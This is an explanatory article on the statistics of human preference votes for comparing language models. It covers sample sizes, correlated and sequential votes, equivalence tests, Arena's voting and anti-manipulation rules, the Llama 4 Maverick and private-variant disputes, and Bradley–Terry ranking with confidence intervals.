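Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and found that six were within ten points of an even split. The typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes to detect a difference. In the median pair of all 34, the better model won about 82% of the time, which 26 votes are enough to detect with 90% power. On BigCodeArena, where people can run the code that models write, 41% of the comparisons were within ten points of an even split. Lee's sample is small, and pairs with a clear difference tended to attract more votes, so the share of close contests on Arena could well be higher than Lee's figure.

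Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin before a laboratory pays for a full test. In Lee's example, a version wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full test needs about 731 votes. A pilot can identify a hopeless plan, but its estimate of the margin is very rough. Winning 56% of 50 votes is compatible with any true win rate from about 42% to 70%, and at 70% the full test would need only 66 votes.

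### When 300 votes are worth 180

These calculations assume that votes are independent, meaning that one vote doesn't help predict the next once the models' overall popularity is known. Several votes on the same prompt break that assumption. If three people judge a prompt that one model misread, all three will probably vote against that model, so the second and third votes add little information.

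Miller's analysis of repeated answers to test questions shows how to measure the information lost when several raters vote on the same prompt. Suppose the share of people who prefer model A on a given prompt is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two raters of the same prompt would then agree 67% of the time, close to the 71% that *GDPval* found among experts. If 100 prompts receive three votes each, the 300 votes are as informative as 180 votes on different prompts. Even unlimited votes on those 100 prompts would be only as informative as 300 votes on 300 different prompts.

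An evaluator who treats related results as independent will report confidence intervals that are too narrow. In DROP, an automated reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. For votes, a simple solution is to reduce each prompt to one verdict before testing, as *WavAlign* did by taking the majority choice.

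This matters for Microsoft's result because a claim of strong agreement between raters implies that at least some tasks had more than one rating. Three ratings for every task would have tripled the counts, and a sign test that treated them all as independent would give a p-value of 0.01 for the win over Sonnet. The published interval of ±0.06 makes it unlikely that the test had that many independent ratings, because 3,828 of them could not give a 95% interval wider than ±0.05. Either most tasks had one rating, or the extra ratings agreed so closely that they added little information. Both possibilities support treating the test as about 1,276 votes.

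Repeated votes by the same rater cause a similar problem. A rater who dislikes long answers will vote against a wordy model again and again. Lee gives the formula for the damage. If each rater casts m votes, and r is the correlation between two votes by the same person, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

If raters' personal win rates for a model typically differ from the average by about five points, r is 0.01. With 65 raters judging 12 prompts each, the factor is then 1.11 and hardly matters. With ten raters judging 128 prompts each, it is 2.27, so 1,200 votes are only as informative as about 530 independent ones. If Microsoft had used only ten raters, its z against Sonnet would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, while its loss to Opus would remain significant, with a z of −2.2.

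Lee checked for correlation in Arena's data and found that grouping votes by prompt made almost no difference, because Arena's users write their own prompts and rarely repeat one. That check does not cover people who vote many times.

With very few raters, the choice of unit of evidence can determine whether a lead is significant. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people scored emotional texts by eight AI systems. Of the 28 pairs of systems, 19 differed significantly when the study treated each text as the unit, as most language research does, but none did when it treated each rater as the unit. The first analysis estimates what these three people would think of more texts by the same systems, and the second estimates what other people would think.

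A test with three raters has very little power, so finding no significant difference in any pair does not show that the systems were equally good. The raters' level of agreement is more telling. All three agreed on which system was better in only 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the seven expected if each had chosen at random.

Adding raters is the obvious remedy. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tests need more votes, and more raters per item, when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits. On a dataset of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. Laboratories are unlikely to hire nearly that many for each prompt, but spreading single votes across many raters gives much of the same benefit.

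### Stopping while ahead

An evaluator who checks the votes as they arrive and stops at the first significant result is more likely to mistake a chance lead for a real one. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 tests with no true difference, checking each after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 observations. At least one check was significant in 16.5% of the tests, more than three times the intended 5%. A chance lead may disappear as more votes arrive, but an evaluator who has already stopped won't see that happen.

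Adding votes after a disappointing result has the same effect. If Microsoft AI had seen p = 0.14 against Sonnet, added 500 tasks and tested again, an ordinary p-value for the combined votes would be too low. The simplest way to prevent this is to set the number of votes in advance.

Some tests also let an evaluator stop at any time. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) adapts one for human votes on language models. The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each vote, stakes 20% of the current total on the new version. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the two versions are equally popular, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare the new version the winner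 as soon as the total reaches 20 dollars, with at most a 5% risk of a false win.

Either version might be better, so the evaluator needs a second gambler who bets on the old one. The evaluator also raises both targets to 40 dollars to keep the total risk at 5%. If the true win rate is 60%, one gambler will reach the target after a little under 200 votes on average, about as many as a fixed test needs. If the difference is larger than expected and the bets grow with it, the evaluator can stop earlier and save more votes. In the *Bayes with No Shame* simulation, a test of this kind gave a false result only 3.1% of the time.

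Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues further reduce the number of votes needed by choosing prompts on which an AI model predicts a clear preference, then reweighting the votes so that the result still describes the original mix of prompts. Lee proves that no method of distributing votes helps much when every kind of prompt is about equally informative, and finds that this is mostly true of Arena's prompts. The two results are compatible because choosing prompts saves votes only if some are much more informative than others and the evaluator can predict which.

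### Showing that two versions are equal

A result that isn't significant does not show that two versions are equally good, because any test is inconclusive if it is small enough. Qian's paper makes this mistake. Human raters picked the supposedly more natural text in 8 of 16 pairs and an AI judge picked it in 9, and Qian concluded that people cannot perceive the difference. But 8 out of 16 is compatible with a true preference from 28% to 72%. Although the AI judge was very good at telling human writing from machine writing, 16 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate preference.

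An evaluator needs an equivalence test to support a claim that two versions are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that the test begins with a margin, declared in advance, below which a difference would not matter. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a lead larger than the margin for the first version and one to rule out such a lead for the second. If both succeed, the versions are equivalent within that margin. In practice, the evaluator checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

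In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate sound settings chosen by a small model and by GPT-4o mini. The study treated any difference below 0.25 points as unimportant. The small model scored 0.115 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The whole interval is within the 0.25-point margin, so the models count as equivalent even though the interval just excludes zero.

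The wider the margin, the less it means to call two versions "equivalent". *NOLLI* (2026), which tested models on the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a difference of ten percentage points, and all 12 models passed. That may be reasonable for puzzle scores, but in a preference test a win rate of 60% would count as a draw under the same margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, instead reported the smallest margin its data would support, so readers can judge whether that margin is small enough.

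Microsoft has described MAI-Thinking-1's result against Sonnet as both a win and a draw. The launch announcement says that users "preferred" the model, and the product page says that raters "prefer" it for overall quality. But a page on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, says that users rated it "at parity" with Sonnet. The Azure page may describe an earlier build, since it also lists a lower score on a mathematics test than the announcement (95.9% against 97.0%) and a shorter limit on the length of text the model can handle.

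The votes support "parity" better than "preferred", but only if parity allows a margin of at least 4.5 points around an even split, because the 90% interval for the win rate runs from 49.8% to 54.5%. The claim of parity is therefore acceptable to a reader who regards a 55% win rate as a draw, but not to one who cares about a two-point difference. If two versions are equally popular, a test with 80% power needs about 860 decisive votes to show that they are within five points of an even split, and about 5,400 to show that they are within two.

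### A certain 51% is still nearly a coin toss

With enough votes, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* had more than 11,000 paired trials and noted that, at that size, even an effect far too small to matter would exclude chance. The same is true of preference tests. If a new version wins 51% of 100,000 independent decisive votes, the p-value is below one in a billion and the 95% interval runs from 50.7% to 51.3%. The preference is almost certainly real, but someone who compared both versions' answers to ten requests a day for a year would prefer the new version only 73 more times than the old one in 3,650 comparisons.

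Whether a 51% win rate matters depends on the decision. A company that answers 100 million requests a day might welcome the new version if it costs no more to run, because users would prefer its answer on two million more requests than they would prefer the old version's. If the new version costs twice as much, or if customers would have to rewrite software built around the old one, 51% is a poor reason to switch. The company can work out what win rate would justify switching before it collects any votes, then use that figure to decide how many votes it needs.

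## How do public voting sites compare models?

Laboratories have less control over a public voting site than over a test they commission. Visitors write the prompts and cast the votes, and the site chooses which models to pair. The laboratories still choose which versions to enter, and that choice led to a serious dispute over the rankings on Arena.

### From prompt to vote

A visitor to Arena opens its battle mode, types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both. Anyone who can't decide can keep talking to the two models, though the average conversation in the site's early data had 1.3 turns. After each vote, the site draws two new models for the next request, even in the same chat.

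Only votes cast before the models' names appear affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In another mode, users choose which two models to compare. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the rankings because they are not blind.

Nobody pays the voters, and Arena tells them there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure. Many votes therefore probably come from people with a real opinion. But someone who sees little difference between the two answers may leave without voting, so the votes could understate how often readers see a tie.

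Since May 2026, Arena has also counted some votes from ordinary chats, in which the user has chosen one model to talk to. In 10% of these chats, the site asks the user to compare answers from two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these comparisons involve longer and harder requests, and more coding. It also reports that voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimates both biases and corrects the scores for them.

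### How the site draws pairs

In the site's original design, Chiang and colleagues drew a pair of models more often if another vote would make its win rate much more precise. If σ measures how much the votes on a pair vary and n is the number of votes it already has, the chance of drawing it was proportional to

σ ÷ √n − σ ÷ √(n + 1)

A pair with 100 votes was therefore about 31 times as likely to come up as an equally variable pair with 1,000.

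Arena now gives most public models an equal chance of being chosen for a battle, according to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. It adjusts these chances to protect the rankings and give visitors a good experience. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Up to 80% of battles can therefore include a model that only its developer can otherwise use.

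Arena has shown some models far more often than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed data on two million battles and a smaller sample they collected from the site in early 2025. In that sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small startup, appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because visitors like them.

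Arena gives votes on common pairings less weight, so showing some models more often than others does not have to bias the rankings. But a model with fewer votes has a wider confidence interval, and its developer has fewer conversations to learn from.

### Keeping out bad votes

Anyone who wants to raise a model's ranking can try to vote for it repeatedly. Blinding makes this harder, but a voter can ask a model who made it.

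Showing a popular model more often also makes its win rate easier to manipulate. Suppose a model has won 500 of its 1,000 decisive votes. Another 111 wins would raise its win rate from 50% to 55%. If the model appears in 2% of battles, one person would need about 5,550 battles to vote for it 111 times. If it appears in 34%, they would need about 330.

Since July 2025, Arena has used a language model to flag conversations in which users try to find out a model's identity. It discards the votes from these conversations, which make up fewer than 4% of the total. Arena also limits how many votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This prevents a few popular requests from dominating the rankings and limits the influence of anyone who pastes the same prompt repeatedly.

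In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Arena doesn't explain in its changelog how it finds them, but Chiang and colleagues described an early method, which compares each vote from an internet address with earlier votes on the same pair of models. If only 10% of earlier voters preferred model Y to model X, a vote for Y gets a p-value of about 0.10. One such vote is unremarkable, but the address begins to look suspicious after five in a row, which give a combined p-value of about 0.01.

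This method works best against people who vote at random or always disagree with the majority. It could miss someone who votes normally until a favorite model appears, or who spreads votes across many addresses. It could also flag an honest voter with unusual taste.

### From university project to $3.1 billion company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

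The site is now far larger, although its published totals are hard to reconcile. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports more than 10 million evaluations. *年入1亿美元！两个90后伯克利室友，搞出最赚钱的AI生意* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives the same figure alongside 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, but does not explain how an evaluation differs from a vote.

The project became a company in April 2025. That September, it started selling AI Evaluations, a service that measures how models perform with Arena's users for laboratories and other businesses. Customers can test models before release. By June 2026, annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a full year) had reached $100 million. Constantin notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service, so it is less secure than subscription income.

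In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Yupp, a rival with a similar plan, announced its closure in March 2026 despite having attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In an interview with its founders, TechCrunch raised the question of whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. Arena says it applies the same rules to every developer and lets outsiders check its work. When Arena, then called LMArena, announced its first funding as a company, it promised to remain "neutral, open, community-driven". It publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data.

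Publishing the code makes it harder for Arena to favor a customer in the calculation, but outsiders can't check votes that Arena keeps private. Even if Arena does the calculation honestly, a laboratory that pays to learn what Arena's users like before it releases a model can benefit by adjusting the model to suit them.

### The two versions of Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the Arena version was not the one Meta had released, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation.

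The experimental version of Meta's Maverick model ranked second on Arena. The released version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That placed it below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Presentation probably explains only part of the difference. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell only to fifth place when Arena adjusted for factors such as length and formatting.

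In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review. The voters had judged a version that people could not download, but Meta used the score to promote the downloadable version. The episode does not show that the voters were wrong about the model they saw.

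### The luckiest of 27

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Developers did not have to publish the results, so they could test many variants and release the one with the highest score.

Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles.

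Part of the highest score is probably luck, as in laboratories' own tests. If a developer entered 27 equally good variants and each got 3,000 decisive votes against opponents of similar strength, chance would typically move each score by about six points. The highest of the 27 would be about 13 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, it would be about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model in Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a developer who is free to publish either score will publish the higher one.

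The two sides disagreed more about how much private testing can raise a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation. Its summary puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in strength, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. On its scale, a model with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6% of decisive votes, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

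Arena's estimate is close to what luck alone should produce. The effect of luck also shrinks after release, as new votes dilute the lucky ones, but a company may already have advertised its ranking by then.

Some variants are more popular than others, and that advantage lasts. When Singh and colleagues entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. Arena considers it good that its votes help developers find their best model, which is reasonable if the goal is to please Arena's voters. But a developer who tests 27 variants has many more chances to find one those voters like than a developer who tests one, and the winner may not be the best at other work.

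Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark designed to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena's data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't measure how much a model would rise in the human rankings.

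Another disagreement was mostly about which models count as open. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which people can download but whose developers may keep the training data or code private. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

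In March 2024, Arena published rules for testing unreleased models, and it said any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which suggests the existing policy did not make this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories during the months they examined.

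### What Arena changed

Arena now ranks only models that the public can use, unless the developer publicly commits to a general release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This rule is meant to address cases like Maverick.

Arena requires models to remain available for at least 30 days and waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a score. Once it starts testing a public model, it does not stop the test or hide the result.

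Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. An earlier LMArena policy applied a special mark only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so the new rule covers many more cases. However, the earlier policy generally required 3,000 votes, or fewer if the ranking was already clear, and a score based on only 1,000 votes is more affected by chance.

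Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena's current policy fully adopts only the last.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive the scores of unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several, with no fixed limit |
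| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No required shares |
| Draw the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from battle mode |

The list is an improvement, because Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. But without a record of every private test, readers still can't tell whether a new model's score is the developer's only result or the best of 27.

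### Asking people in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, designed its voting site as a chat service. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), registered users talk to a model of their choice, and the site occasionally asks them to compare that model's next answer with one from another model. The site hides both models' names until the user votes for left, right, "both good" or "both bad".

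Users can decline to vote only before they see the answers, so they can decline because they are busy or dislike voting, but not because of what the answers contain. If they could skip after reading, they might skip close or tedious comparisons, and the remaining votes would exaggerate the differences between models.

The conversation continues from the winning answer, which gives users a reason to choose the answer they actually want. However, one of the two models is always the one the user had already chosen, and its answer may fit better with the conversation so far. Scale AI includes this possible advantage in its calculation, as Arena now does for models from the same company.

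Scale AI verifies its users and allows each person one account, which makes repeated voting harder. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95.3% of the total, so a few heavy users could not dominate the results. The voters were still far from representative of the public. Their median age was 31, and 88.6% had a college degree.

The two sites also differ in what data they share. Arena shares conversations with developers and publishes some of its votes, which helps outsiders check the rankings but also helps developers train for them. Scale AI promised not to give outsiders the votes behind its rankings, or any similar data less than 60 days old. This gives developers less opportunity to tailor their models to the test, but outsiders have to trust that Scale AI counted the votes correctly.

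## How are votes among many models turned into one ranking?

Each vote on a public site compares two models, but the site publishes one ranking of hundreds. A model's win rate depends on its opponents, so sorting the models by win rate would not work. Command A, for example, had win rates of 71.7% against Llama 3.3 70B and 30.7% against GPT-4.5. Its overall win rate would be about 68% if it faced Llama in nine of every ten votes and GPT-4.5 in the other, and about 35% if those proportions were reversed.

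A round robin, in which every model meets every other equally often, would solve this but takes too many votes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, 2026). A list of 300 models has 44,850 pairs, so 100 votes on each would take about 4.5 million votes, and adding one more model would take another 30,000. Ranking sites instead estimate each model's strength from whatever comparisons they have.

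### One score per model

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, λ, and predicts that A beats B with probability

λA ÷ (λA + λB)

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 2 in 60% of votes. Arena converts strengths into scores on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength:

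gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(λA ÷ λB)

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. In each pair the winner is 1.5 times as strong as the loser, which is a gap of about 70 points. A is then about 141 points above C. It is also 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong, so it should beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

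With hundreds of models, no set of scores reproduces every result exactly, so the site chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. If the scores give A a chance p of beating B, the probability of a particular sequence of 60 wins and 40 losses is p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰. Multiplying these probabilities for all pairs gives the likelihood of all the votes. In the example, gaps of 70 points make the votes 56 times as probable as three equal scores would, and no other gaps make them more probable. For a full ranking, a computer finds the best scores by logistic regression, a standard statistical technique.

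If a model has won all its votes, raising its score always raises the likelihood, so no finite score fits best. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, adds a penalty for extreme scores, which keeps the result finite.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A site therefore has to choose the overall level arbitrarily. Arena set the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, at 1114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

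### Why not update the scores after every vote?

People often call Arena's scores Elo scores, after the chess rating system that Arena used before it switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. Elo uses the same formula for the chance of winning but adjusts the scores after each game:

new score = old score + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the rating changes. Suppose K is 32, two models start at 1000 and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favorite, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second game. A finishes at 998.5, three points below B. If B had won first, A would finish three points ahead. Bradley–Terry uses all the votes at once, so it gives the two models equal scores in either order.

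Old votes on a fixed version of a language model are as informative as new ones, because the model doesn't improve or decline. Chess players do, which is why it makes sense to give their recent games more influence. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a score updated vote by vote never settles on a final value. However, it adapts when the voters or their requests change, unlike a Bradley–Terry score calculated from all past votes.

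Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports another weakness of Elo. In a University of Michigan comparison of ranking systems, Elo's results depended heavily on settings such as K. Bradley–Terry was accurate when every model had the same number of comparisons, but could overrate a new model when the numbers were uneven. Glicko, which is used in e-sports and tracks how uncertain each rating is, was the most consistent. Uneven numbers of comparisons matter less when a ranking publishes a confidence interval with each score and readers check it.

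### What a tie does to the gap

The original Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. Huang and colleagues explain that Arena counts each decisive vote as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. Treating ties this way is the same as giving each side half a win. Arena's researchers also suggested dropping ties.

Another option is a model that predicts ties. In the one that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, a voter picks a winner only if one answer seems better by more than a certain threshold. The computer estimates the threshold along with the scores. Applied to the two invented tests from the discussion of win rates, each with an eight-vote lead, the three methods give these gaps:

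| Treatment of ties | 48 wins, 12 ties, 40 losses | 18 wins, 72 ties, 10 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win to each side (Arena) | 28 points | 28 points |
| Left out | 32 points | 102 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 28 points | 59 points |

As with win rates, the choice matters mainly when ties are common, where it can more than triple the gap. The Rao–Kupper model uses more of the information in the votes but is harder to fit. Aczel and colleagues warn that when the model includes ties, a common method of fitting Bradley–Terry can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

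Arena's ranking now combines sets of votes with and without ties. Arena inserts some comparisons into ordinary chats and lets users skip them. It discards the skips, so every vote it keeps from these comparisons picks a winner. If people skip the closest comparisons, a growing share of these votes could widen the gaps in the ranking even if people's preferences stay the same. To correct these votes for the left-hand and same-company biases, Arena adds a term to its formula for each bias. It estimates how many points each advantage is worth and leaves those points out of the models' scores. Arena adjusts for length and formatting in the same way.

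### Why some votes count more than others

If the Bradley–Terry formula described people's preferences perfectly, it would not matter which pairs of models were compared most often. When it doesn't, the choice of pairs can determine which model ranks first. Suppose people prefer D to E 55% of the time and D to F 60% of the time, but E to F 90% of the time. D ranks first if enough of the votes compare it with E, but E can rank first if most votes compare D or E with F.

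If E and D meet in 1,000 battles and each of the other two pairs meets in 100, Bradley–Terry puts D about 23 points ahead of E. With the same voter preferences but an equal number of battles for all three pairs, it puts E about 51 points ahead of D.

To keep the draw from affecting the ranking, Chiang and colleagues divided each vote by the chance that the site would draw that pair. In the example, a vote on D and F would count ten times as much as one on D and E. The scores then estimate what the results would be if every pair met equally often. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the site's current rankings, also reweights votes so that models with fewer battles are ranked fairly.

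Reweighting removes the bias but adds noise. The 100 votes on D and F now count as much as 1,000, so a few odd ones can shift the scores noticeably. If the site never draws a pair, there are no votes to reweight, and the ranking relies entirely on the formula for that pair.

### Putting an interval around a score

One way to calculate a confidence interval for a score is the bootstrap, which uses the votes to simulate repeated tests. For the 100 votes on A and B, a computer draws one vote at random, puts it back, and repeats this until it has drawn 100, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the gap from this new set, then repeats the whole process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For A's 60 wins out of 100, it would run from about 3 to 144 points, so 100 votes barely establish that A is ahead.

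Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with a direct formula, the sandwich estimator, and chose the sandwich estimator because its intervals were narrower in large samples. It measures how much the votes scatter around the predictions, so its intervals remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about some pairs. In that case, the intervals are for the best-fitting scores, and a narrow interval does not show that those scores predict individual pairs well. LMArena also replaced the bootstrap with a direct calculation in its newer code, which, together with other improvements, made the code more than 30 times as fast.

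A rough rule follows from the standard error of a win rate. For a model that has n votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, the 95% interval is about

± 680 ÷ √n points

At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, that is ±22 points. With 4,000 votes it is ±11.

### Reading the top of Arena's ranking

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking at the end of November 2026. The scores in the table come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results. The words in brackets are settings for how long a model reasons. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores and counts each tie as half a win.

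| Rank | Model | Score, with 95% interval | Votes | Carbon's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
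| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is rated two points above Opus 4.7, so voters should prefer Opus 4.6 50.3% of the time. Neon, in third place, is 30 points above Claude Opus 4.8, in 30th, so voters should prefer Neon 54.3% of the time. For a 100-point gap, the figure is 64%.

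Price differences can be far larger. In an earlier snapshot of Arena's page, Claude Fable 5 scored 1506 and was listed at $40 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while GLM 5.3 Flash scored 1475 and was listed at $0.21. The formula predicts that voters would prefer Claude Fable 5 about 54% of the time, but its price was 190 times as high. For a company whose requests resemble those on Arena, the more expensive model may not be worth the extra money.

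These win chances depend on Arena's scale, and two descriptions of it are misleading. Angelopoulos and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both write that Arena multiplies its raw scores by 400, but their formulas use natural logarithms instead of base 10. On that scale, a 100-point lead would mean a win rate of only 56%. Arena's published intervals show that it uses the base-10 chess scale. With 4,255 votes, Carbon's interval should be about ±10 points on that scale and about ±24 with natural logarithms, and Arena reports ±10.

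Scores can be compared only within one ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1502 points for text and 1822 for web development, but this does not mean it is better at web development, because the two rankings are based on different votes and opponents.

Between the previous week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) and the later one, no model that stayed in the top ten gained or lost more than one point. A one-point gain was still enough to move Kimi K3.1 Pro from 29th to 27th, which IT之家 described as the most noticeable rise by a Chinese model. The steady scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because the two weeks' rankings share most of their votes. About 94% of the votes behind Argon's score, for instance, were already included a week earlier.

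### Overlapping intervals are not a test

IT之家 treats differences within the margin of error as ties, and many readers do the same whenever two intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals can hide a significant difference. Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and Muse Wonder's from 1506 to 1518, so they overlap slightly. To test the 15-point gap, a reader needs the interval for the gap itself. If the errors in the two scores are independent, it is

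√(10² + 6²) = 11.7 points on either side

The gap is therefore between about 3 and 27 points, which excludes zero. The two scores are rarely both off by their full margins in opposite directions. Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon has an interval of ±11.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the two scores is about 41% larger than a proper test requires. If there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.6% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. This strictness is useful when scanning a whole ranking for differences, because the top ten models form 45 pairs, and a 5% error rate in each could easily produce a few false differences. Carbon also has the fewest votes in the table, and the model at the top of a list is more likely than others to have had good luck.

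Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's place, running from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval has an upper end above the model's lower end. Among the ten models in the table, Carbon's spread is 1 to 4 and Muse Wonder's is 1 to 8. Arena considers models tied if their spreads overlap, so it counts these two as tied, although a direct test shows a difference between them. Testing the gap between two models is therefore a better way to tell whether one beats the other than comparing their spreads.

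### Two votes that changed first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the winner. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. This took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Recalculating every ranking confirmed the changes they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the winner.

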